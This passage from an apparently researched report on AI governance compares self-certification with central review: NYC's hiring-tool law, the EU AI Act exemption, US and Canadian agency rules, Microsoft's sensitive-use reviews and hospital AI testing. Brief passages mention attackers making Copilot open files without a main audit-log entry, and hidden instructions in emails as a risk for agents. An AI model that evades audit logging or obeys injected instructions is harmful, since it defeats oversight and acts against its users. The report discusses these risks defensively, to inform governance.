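Many of the sponsors profit from concern about unapproved AI. BlackFog sells data security, OneTrust sells governance software, and EY and KPMG sell assurance and advice. A sponsor can exaggerate a problem without inventing results by asking whether something has ever happened, defining "unapproved" broadly and putting the largest number in the headline. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) has this kind of headline. Even if the figure is exact, it doesn't show whether employees at those companies work around the policies daily or once a year.

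The samples are another weakness. Online panels probably attract people who are comfortable with technology, and therefore with AI. DORA had a similar problem because it recruited through DevOps channels. Chance matters less, since it would usually move a result from a random sample of 1,000 people by no more than about 3 points. The Lenovo and Pollfish figures differ by more than 40 points, and most of that gap must come from whom the surveys asked and what they counted.

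Medical researchers have been more cautious, but their surveys mostly measure AI use in general. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* found that 65.3% of 1,136 US nurses had used generative AI for a work task in the past year. The nurses came from a commercial panel, and many may have had permission. *General practitioners’ opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* surveyed 1,005 family doctors and notes that it remains unclear what use is authorised, so some may have chosen not to disclose theirs. A survey can't reliably count unauthorised use if doctors don't know what is authorised.

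Few surveys connect bypass to harm. In EY's September survey, 36% of companies had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects, but that figure and the 47% don't show whether the same companies were involved. Neely adds that formal assurance reviews found problems at 92% of the organisations that used them, and changed some deployment decisions. If the problems were serious, skipping review is harmful. But EY sells such reviews, and a reviewer can nearly always find something to improve.

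In IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, one in five of the breached organisations had a breach involving unapproved AI, and those with a lot of unapproved AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, according to Canale and Soulis. In IBM's 2026 study, unapproved AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous share, according to the consultancy EWSolutions. These figures suggest that unapproved AI can cause harm, but IBM only studied organisations that had suffered a breach, so its data can't show how often unapproved use leads to one. Companies with a lot of unapproved AI may also have weak security in general, which would make their breaches more expensive anyway.

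### No direct comparison of the two gates

No published study seems to compare bypass under self-certification with bypass under central approval. Van der Meulen and colleagues come closest. They contrast FinCo with another highly regulated organisation, where teams could start low-risk projects on their own using approved tools, but they give no figures for unapproved use at either. Canale and Soulis cite a model in which banning employees' own AI tools leaves risk almost unchanged. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and a ban differs from central approval, where a committee sometimes approves requests.

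A large company could compare the two controls by randomly assigning departments to committee approval or self-certification. If 30% of staff had an unapproved tool under committee approval and 20% did under self-certification, a study with about 300 employees in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more employees, because colleagues copy each other's tools.

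The company should not rely on asking staff, since they might answer more honestly under one gate than the other. Canale and Soulis built a free program, Agent Detector, that checks Windows computers for AI agents every hour and tells the user what it finds without blocking anything. In tests on one workstation, it detected all 12 synthetic agents in most runs and raised no false alarms on ordinary programs that behaved like agents. About one scan in three detected an agent that ran only intermittently, so repeated scans would probably find most agents of that kind. The program would still miss very short-lived agents and anything on an employee's own phone.

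## Compliance records of AI rules that rely on self-classification

It is hard to tell from surveys of unapproved AI use whether staff are ignoring a rule or think it doesn't apply to them. Regulators face the same difficulty with some AI rules, which let the user or supplier of a system decide whether the strict requirements apply. This *self-classification* comes before any self-certification, because a team will only certify its compliance if it has decided that the rules apply to it.

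Suppose the retailer with the refund agent also buys software that reads job applications and scores each applicant. In New York City, the retailer would decide whether the city's law on hiring tools applied. In the European Union, the software's supplier would decide whether the software was high-risk. If a US or Canadian government department bought the software, its own staff would make the first judgement.

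### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 after two delays. It prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

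This "bias audit" tests the tool and does not check whether a declaration is true. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

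Under the city's final rule, software counts as a decision tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law would apply if the retailer gave the software's score 40% of the weight, work experience 35% and a written test 25%. If the retailer then cut the score's weight to 30% and raised experience to 45%, the law would no longer apply, though the software would be the same and many of the same people might still be rejected.

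The employer makes this judgement in private. It files no form and gives no reasons, so an auditor has no declaration to check.

### What 391 employers had posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students, who searched for the required documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers might. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to check its website and its pages on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted a bias audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both.

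The roughly 95% of employers with a missing document did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have paid for an audit and hidden the results. It may have sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows, or put the documents where the students couldn't find them.

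Some of these reasons are lawful and some are not, but a job seeker or other outsider who finds no document on the website can't tell whether its absence is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit, but a compliance rate can't be calculated without knowing how many employers the law covered. At most 70% of covered employers complied with the posting rule if the law covered 20 of the 267, and at most 10% if it covered 140.

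The researchers also arranged for employers to receive emails asking whether the search had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This suggests that many employers had made a decision about the law rather than overlooked it. But employers with something to hide were probably less likely to reply, and nobody checked whether the 23 were right.

Some of the public statements suggest that employers misunderstood the test for whether a tool is covered. Several assured applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but a tool is also covered if its output has the most weight. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The count of posted audits is therefore also unreliable because some of the 18 employers that posted one may not have needed to.

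One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The study does not show whether the law prevented harm from biased tools or wrongly blocked fair ones that saved time.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators generally start to suspect discrimination. The tools may have been that fair, but people in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the search began, one employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups.

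An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it, because the audit could help someone sue for discrimination. Bad results in New York may therefore never be published, whereas auditors in the Gujarat trial reported bad pollution readings as good ones.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found more audits by searching longer. They spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may not meet the city's test, so companies without an audit may not have needed one.

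The city had no central collection of the reports. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could verify their data. Gerchick and colleagues also found that the audits lacked the race or sex of many applicants. Depending on that missing information, tools that seemed above 0.8 could often have been below it.

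### How New York City enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. But applicants rarely know that software has scored them unless the employer sends the notice, so those who should have received it but didn't are the least likely to complain.

The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). A low number of complaints is therefore very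 weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology experts.

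The choice of companies may matter even more than the quality of the review. The department took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so it checked no company that had not published one. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, it should have concentrated on those companies.

A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts separately, so a full year at the top rate would cost $547,500. If an employer expects publishing a bad audit to cost it $100,000 in legal trouble, even a year of top-rate fines would make withholding the audit more expensive only if the chance of detection is above 18%, based on multiplying the fine by that chance. The real chance was probably close to zero for an employer that posted nothing and attracted no complaints.

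The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence means little, because the department had hardly looked for any. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits, report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a way of finding violations without complaints. It also declined to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

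Wright and colleagues thought that the department could not investigate on its own initiative under the law, but the Comptroller's audit concluded that it could. If the Comptroller is right, the department chose not to check employers that disclosed nothing.

Enforcement may become tougher. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department to act more aggressively across its work under Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official who became commissioner in 2026, and notes that the department's funding and staff have grown. But extra staff will have little effect on employers that disclose nothing unless someone asks them what software they use.

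### The European Union's exemption for listed uses

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. A *provider*, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can still decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's text as revised in July 2026.

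Under Article 6(3), the system must pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
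- It does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance at work.

If the retailer's hiring software only copied dates from CVs into a spreadsheet, its provider could probably claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. If the software scored applicants, it would almost certainly be profiling them and so be high-risk. Unlike in New York, the retailer could not avoid the rules by having managers give the score less weight.

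A tool that summarises each job application for a manager is harder to classify. Its work might seem only preparatory, but a manager may reject an applicant because the summary left out their most relevant job. Whether the tool "materially influences" the decision depends on how often managers read the original applications, which the provider may not know.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into use, and show the assessment to regulators on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Commission had proposed dropping registration for exempt systems, but negotiators kept the requirement. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) lists registration among the terms agreed in May, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus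 final green light* (2026) advises companies to keep both registration and the written assessment on their compliance checklists.

Registration lets regulators take a random sample of exempt systems, ask for the assessments and estimate how many are wrong, which New York's regulators can't do. The sample would still omit systems whose providers wrongly believe they aren't on the list, because those providers wouldn't register them. Regulators can't tell these providers apart from those that are right not to register.

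Under Article 43, providers that classify a listed system as high-risk usually check its compliance themselves, without waiting for outside approval. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers can use internal checks only if they have followed official European standards or specifications. Otherwise, they must go to an accredited outside assessor.

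AI used in products such as machinery or medical devices is classified differently. It is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if existing product law requires an outside assessment. The 2026 amendments narrowed this category by excluding software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The manufacturer will usually be the first to judge whether a failure would create such a danger.

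Most providers of listed systems don't face a long wait for review, which removes one reason to misclassify. They still have to pay for risk management, testing and documentation if they classify a system as high-risk, and some companies will claim the exemption just to avoid that cost.

The penalties are much larger than New York's. Regulators can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The cap is lower for small companies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. If misclassification saves that company €300,000, the expected fine exceeds the gain if the chance of paying the maximum is above 1%. But regulators would have to show that the company meant to avoid the rules, which could be difficult because the conditions are so open to interpretation.

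No compliance record exists yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator. They postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes them as still in draft when the amendments came out in July.

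The best available evidence is therefore the earlier research by appliedAI and by Schnitzer and colleagues, which suggests that people find the categories hard to apply even when they have nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Providers will have money at stake, so they could easily make errors more often, and more of their errors will probably favour the exemption.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

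US federal agencies classify their own uses of AI under an April 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. The memorandum also lists purposes presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can still conclude that a particular use on the list doesn't meet the definition.

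An agency that interviewed only the ten job applicants with the highest software scores would be putting the software to a high-impact use. If its managers instead read every application and also glanced at the score, the agency could argue that the score was not a principal basis for the decision. As in New York, the classification depends on how people use the software, which an outsider can't see.

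High-impact uses need safeguards, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these in place. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency's chief AI officer, working with other officials, may waive a safeguard for a specific system if the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

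The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the waiver with its justification. The waiver is a central approval to leave out a safeguard, because the officer is normally outside the team that runs the system. But the officer works for the same agency, whose leaders may want the system running by a certain date.

A waiver attracts more attention than a decision that a use isn't high-impact. Each agency publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses and answers one multiple-choice question on whether each use is high-impact. If it answers yes for a system in full operation, it must complete nine more fields, on matters such as testing, independent review and staff training, all of which it skips if it answers no. An agency that wants to avoid a safeguard quietly therefore has a reason to answer no rather than request a waiver. To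 find out whether agencies do this, someone would have to examine a sample of the uses they marked as not high-impact.

OMB names 20 common uses of commercial AI that agencies can certify in bulk instead of listing each instance. They include drafting documents, summarising reports, generating code and sorting incoming email. If staff in many offices use AI to draft documents, the agency reports this once. OMB considered listing every instance impracticable, and thousands of entries about meeting notes would also make the dangerous uses harder to find.

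Agencies must still report high-impact uses individually, even if they resemble something on the list, but someone has to recognize them as high-impact. "Prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails" could describe software that moves newsletters out of an official's inbox, or software that ranks some disabled people's requests for help last. The second might well be high-impact, and an agency that certified all its email sorting together could easily miss it.

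A use can also change so that it no longer fits its category on the bulk list. An agent that drafts replies to the public fits the category for first drafts, but not if the agency later lets it send the replies and close the cases. Nothing in the bulk certification would alert anyone to that change before the next yearly report.

In 2023, before the high-impact category existed, GAO reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the inventories. An inventory shows which uses an agency calls high-impact, but readers cannot tell from it whether the agency is right or what it left out.

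An agency may withhold an AI use from its public inventory for legal reasons, but not to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or a violation of the law. If it withholds a use that has a waiver, it must still include that use in its published count of waivers. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory.

New York City has a similar weakness in its records of its agencies' AI use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a state report that criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest yearly report documented a record number of tools. Agencies could have been reporting more honestly, or they could just have bought more AI.

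### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada relies less on a department's overall judgement to classify a system. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a permit. The assessment is an online questionnaire in which each answer about the system's risks earns points, and the total places the system in one of four tiers, from Level I to Level IV.

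Other questions cover safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If those answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. A system with a risk score of 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II. The deduction rewards real safeguards, but teams report those safeguards themselves, so a few generous answers could have the same effect.

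The level determines who else must review or approve the system. Under the 2023 revision of the directive, a Level I system needs no outside review. From Level II up, the department must have at least one qualified expert review the system or choose an alternative, such as publishing its specifications in an academic journal. The directive calls this "peer review". The expert, who may be a government employee, an academic or a contractor, comments on the system but does not approve it. A Level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

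The example system that dropped from Level III to Level II would therefore no longer need the senior official's approval. A department in a hurry gains most from generous answers when its score is just above a boundary. An auditor could look for an unusual number of scores just below each boundary, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

Departments must publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can read the individual answers behind a classification and challenge any that seem wrong. For example, if a department says that its decisions are easy to reverse, a lawyer who has struggled to get one reversed can dispute that answer.

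A missing assessment, like a missing notice in New York, may or may not be a violation. The system may predate the requirement, or the department may have decided that the system doesn't support an administrative decision. A department might decide this about software that only sorts applications into simple and complex ones, even though people whose applications are marked complex could wait months longer. The number of published assessments therefore can't show what share of departments comply.

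### Who would notice a wrong answer

The four systems differ most in what happens after someone classifies a use wrongly.

| | Who classifies | Who checks | What the public can see | Cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer | A city department, mostly after complaints | Bias audits and notices, only from employers that accept that the law applies | Up to $1,500 a day |
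| European Union | The provider | National regulators, who can request the assessment | A database entry for listed systems that claim the exemption | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US federal agencies | The agency | OMB, which reviews the agency's submission | The inventory, including the agency's answer on high impact, and summaries of waivers | No set fine |
| Canada | The department | Experts from Level II, senior officials or ministers from Level III | The completed questionnaire | No set fine |

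A large fine does little to deter false self-classification if nobody can detect it. New York fines employers by the day but keeps no list of those that decided they were exempt. Canada has no set fine, but departments publish their answers, so a journalist or an opposition politician might find a false one. The EU will have both a list and large fines from late 2027, so it offers the best chance of deterring false answers, provided that regulators check some of the entries.

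If one part of a government fines another, taxpayers pay, and the official who gave the wrong answer may not notice. Publishing that official's name beside the answer might work better than a fine, though these records contain no evidence on this. Employees can also expose a false answer. Whistleblowers helped to make false certifications expensive for US defence contractors. In New York, an employee who knows that a score alone decides who is hired can only use the city's complaint system.

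None of the four rules has a measured error rate, but New York could get one from a fairly inexpensive survey. The department could choose 60 employers at random from those that advertise jobs in the city and have posted nothing, and ask each what hiring software it uses and how much weight it gives the output. If 6 of the 60 were covered, the true share among all such employers would probably be between 4% and 21%. The department would also learn how many of them had misunderstood the test and how many had understood it and set the weight just below the limit.

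## Designs that combine self-certification with review

Canada's questionnaire and the EU's rules on high-risk systems both use people's answers about their own AI systems to decide how much outside checking those systems need. A company can do the same on a smaller scale by letting teams with ordinary uses certify themselves and start, while teams with riskier uses wait for a reviewer.

### How a mixed gate works

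The team fills in a short form about what the tool can do, whose data it reads and whom it could harm. The answers place the use in a risk tier. In a low tier, the team confirms that it meets a few fixed conditions, the company adds the use to a register, and work starts the same day. In a high tier, the form goes to reviewers outside the team, who approve the use, refuse it or ask for changes. The company can also add a middle tier that needs only peer review, and a list of uses that nobody may approve.

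Reviewers then see far fewer cases. Suppose again that staff attempt 1,000 uses, 20 of them dangerous, and, with invented rates, that they bypass the form for 10% of the dangerous uses and 10% of the harmless ones. Of the rest, the form sends 80% of the dangerous uses and 15% of the harmless ones to reviewers, who stop 80% of the dangerous uses they see. The office then reviews about 147 uses and stops about 11.5 of the 20 dangerous ones. The committee in the earlier example reviewed 700 uses to stop 11.2. With the same staff, the office could therefore spend nearly five times as long on each case. If its reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of the harmless uses they see, they block about 13, compared with the committee's 69.

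These results depend on how well the form sorts uses. If it sends only half of the dangerous uses to review, the gate stops 7.2 of the 20. The form must send at least 78% of them for the gate to match the committee. Better reviewers can't make up for bad sorting, because a dangerous use in the wrong tier never reaches them.

A design that combines self-certification with review still relies on self-certification at its most important step, because the team's own answers determine whether its tool is reviewed. The team may honestly misunderstand a question, as some employees did when they classified their own systems under the EU's AI Act, or it may be in a hurry and choose the answer that avoids a wait.

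### Making the sorting harder to get wrong

Factual questions leave less room for both problems and are easier to audit. A form can replace "Is this use high-risk?" with "Can the agent send money without a person's confirmation?" Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar change, in which employees now answer a small set of fact-based questions about a product and software uses the answers to assign its requirements. Microsoft also added quality control to check that the assessments suit the product.

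Software can also check some of the answers against the agent's permissions. If a team declares that its agent can't make payments but the agent's account has permission to make them, software can send the form to a reviewer. This works only if each agent has its own account. If an agent uses an employee's login, the company can't tell its actions from the employee's.

Automatic checks also need complete logs. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in other logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. A company that kept only the main log could not have made that search.

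An agent's permissions reveal little about its purpose. An agent that schedules interviews and one that rejects applicants may both have permission to read job applications. Random audits therefore have to check what agents are used for, mainly in the low tier.

An expiry date makes the team review its answers. The hospital system NYU Langone built a reminder to review software that gives doctors alerts and advice, according to *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*. Managers can ask the person responsible for each alert to document a review, and a committee can track the replies. A reminder is weaker than an expiry date because the alert keeps running if nobody responds.

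Some changes, such as a new tool, data source or group of users, should prompt a review before the expiry date. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a proposed protocol for AI in virtual-reality psychotherapy, uses scores to trigger review. Practitioners complete a one-page checklist before they start, name the clinician who signs it off, and score the tool every quarter. They send the tool to a committee if any part of the score rises by a point or the total crosses 8.

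A coarse score would miss some changes. If the refund agent's limit rises from £50 to £200, the answer to "Can it issue payments?" is still yes. The company should record the limit itself so the payment system can alert reviewers when someone changes it.

A change to the underlying model is harder to spot because the agent's permissions stay the same. The company could require the vendor to give notice, or keep the agent on a set model version where the vendor allows it. In either case, it could repeat the agent's tests before switching to the new model.

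### The refund agent at a mixed gate

Suppose the retailer's form has four questions.

| Question | The team's answer | How the company can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does customer data stay in approved systems? | Yes | Network and account settings | Low tier |
| Does the agent read messages from outside the company? | Yes | Mailbox permissions | Low tier, unless it can also act alone |
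| Can it move money without a person's confirmation? | Yes, up to £50 | Payment permissions | Review |
| Does it help decide on jobs, credit, health care or benefits? | No | Random audit | Low tier |

The team's answer to the question about money sends the agent to review. Because the agent also reads outside messages, the reviewer asks for the results of tests with hostile emails. The team has tested only ordinary complaints, so it has to run the hostile-email tests before launch. Even if the team had answered the money question wrongly, the check of payment permissions would have sent the form to review.

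The team could also start with an agent that only drafts refunds for a person to confirm. That version stays in the low tier and can begin the same afternoon. When the team asks for permission to issue refunds automatically, the request triggers a review before the agent gets the new access. The team gets some use from the agent while it waits, and the reviewer can see how often staff corrected its drafts.

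The weak point of this arrangement is the confirmation. A tired employee might approve fifty drafts in a minute, and the declaration would still be literally true. The company could check the log for how long each confirmation took.

### Microsoft's reviews of sensitive uses

Microsoft has run a large review process of this kind since 2019, mainly for the AI products it develops. Product teams assess their own systems, including foreseeable uses that the systems were not designed for. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, a team must notify the central Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use", meaning a use that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights.

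From July 2025 to June 2026, the company carried out more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. The sensitive-use team has handled over 1,900 cases since 2019, so its caseload in those 12 months was about twice the earlier yearly average. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or systems with similar autonomy.

These figures measure the reviewers' workload but don't show how many uses the reviewers refused or changed, or how long teams waited. An older Biometric Update article, *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, reports Microsoft's claim that it had declined to build and deploy some applications. Reviewers can evidently stop a product, but the refusal rate could be very low or substantial.

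Reports of problems after release give a rough idea of what the reviews miss. In 2025, Microsoft's security response centre opened more than 600 full cases on AI safety or security. About 40% were not vulnerabilities or safety harms, or staff could not reproduce them. That leaves several hundred cases, but some may concern older products or attack methods that were unknown at the time of review. Microsoft could learn more by tracing each case to the original assessment and checking whether the team had put the product in the right tier.

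Microsoft, for example, reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars, as a sensitive use because of its agentic capabilities. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, identified hidden instructions as one of the main risks. The product team then ran its own tests and added safeguards. Cowork has only the permissions of the person using it, and that person must approve any action that sends or changes content unless the original instructions already allowed it. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks but gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the safeguards helped.

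A newer part of Microsoft's rules is closer to the check an ordinary company would make before adopting an AI tool. It covers AI applications from other suppliers that Microsoft adopts for its staff or customers. The team determines whether its use of the application is sensitive or restricted. Sensitive uses go to review, and restricted ones can't proceed. The team also records the application's intended use and known limits in an internal register. Microsoft doesn't give a separate count of reviews for these applications.

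### Stanford's condition on research grants

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which covers harms to society that an ordinary ethics board does not consider. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI grant programmes submit a statement of the risks and what they will do about them. The funder chooses the proposals it wants to support, and at least two members of a faculty panel then read each selected proposal. The researchers receive no money until the process ends.

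In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all 6 large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. As with the change boards that rejected nothing, this could mean that the panel improved the risky projects or that it was too lenient.

The changes were real, though some were modest. Researchers developing an AI tutor agreed to design it for classrooms with a teacher present, after the panel asked whether schools might use it to replace teachers. Another team was developing noninvasive ways to measure stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers could misuse the technology, but offered little beyond a promise to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of discussion, it agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in all its papers. Those explanations might influence other engineers,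 but they wouldn't stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Depending on how the other 12 projects would have answered, the share across all 35 could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. Some respondents had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of the review.

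Among survey respondents whom the panel had asked for a reply, 67% reported an influence on the design. Since there were at most 10 such projects, about half or more of the other respondents must have reported one too. This somewhat supports the claim that people plan more carefully when they expect a review. But every team also received the panel's comments, so the survey can't separate the effect of writing the statement from the effect of reading the comments.

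In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The panel changed the form so that researchers had to describe specific measures and build them into the project. A company could likewise ask a team what it has done to prevent a data leak, instead of how likely it thinks one is.

By late 2024, the panel had worked on more than 160 proposals with over $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Because these risks are so common, a process that combines self-certification with review needs narrow questions. If answering yes to "Could this tool be biased?" triggered a review, most teams would have to wait for one.

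Examples on the form can help honest applicants notice risks. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and an example in the instructions led it to realise that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. The team proposed safeguards, the panel wanted stronger ones, and the researchers later came back voluntarily for more advice. Bernstein and colleagues also planned to re-examine projects each year through their grant reports. This would catch some changes of direction but could miss a new risk for months.

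### Testing and approval in hospitals

Hospitals often test AI locally because a model that works well on one group of patients may do worse on another. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes a four-phase process with checkpoints for clinical algorithms at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina. Developers first measure how the model performs on past cases. In a later phase, "silent evaluation", the hospital runs the model on new patients, normally without showing clinicians the results. The retailer could test its refund agent the same way, by comparing the refunds the agent would have issued with what staff actually did.

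Silent testing is informative but can be slow. If a model predicts a complication that affects 2% of patients, a hospital that admits 50 patients a day needs 100 days to collect 100 cases. Even an instant committee decision would not shorten that period.

*Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* describes a much smaller local test, in which a laboratory checked an AI tool on 20 past cases. In every case, the tool agreed with the earlier diagnosis and with outside pathologists affiliated with the vendor. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about one in six. The laboratory reasonably addresses this risk by having its pathologists see every unaltered slide and make the final diagnosis. A company couldn't rely on the same safeguard for an agent that acts without supervision.

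How a hospital classifies a project can also determine how much checking it gets. In one hospital, the ethics committee classified a language model for health records as a "practice study", so staff could use it without a formal clinical trial protocol. According to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, the medical leadership then authorised the tool, and doctors from several specialties examined it in a one-hour session before launch. An hour may have been enough for an optional tool that did not change clinical responsibilities, but it is too short to reveal rare errors.

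Recommendations for hospitals are often stricter. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* collects recommendations from published frameworks, including one for a committee of clinicians, data scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patients. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* would require an ethics committee's approval for "innovative" and "experimental" uses. In one of its examples, an AI system would discuss consent with patients before surgery, and the surgeon would review every conversation at first and later perhaps only the difficult ones.

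Medical models also change after approval. *AEGIS* proposes using fixed performance thresholds to determine whether a new version is approved, approved with conditions, sent to clinicians or rejected. In a trial with a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the sixth version received only conditional approval because of differences between sites. The seventh was sent to clinicians because it performed worse than a fixed reference. The trial showed that the thresholds could sort versions into different outcomes, but it did not measure whether patients were safer.

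Measured approval times for hospital AI committees are hard to find. A hospital that wants to publish them should record the dates of the request, the end of testing, the committee's decision and the launch. Without these dates, time spent on a long silent evaluation could be mistaken for delay by the committee.

### Scoring an agent's risk

Several proposals from 2026 would replace or strengthen the short form that a team fills in to launch an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a detailed questionnaire. The person completing it assigns the agent one of five autonomy levels and scores it from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how closely people supervise it, how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension, or the highest autonomy level, puts the agent in the high tier.

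Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging could not hide a serious risk. They also calculate an average, but it never changes the tier, because an agent can average 1.5 or more only if it scores at least one 2, which already makes it medium-risk.

A 3 on any one of the twelve dimensions puts an agent in the high tier, so the rule produces many false alarms. If the scorer wrongly gives a 3 on each dimension 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, 46% of the agents that belong in a lower tier will end up in the high one. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent and rated none low-risk. Even a coding tool that only suggests text was medium-risk, so a company that let only the low tier skip review would have to review nearly everything.

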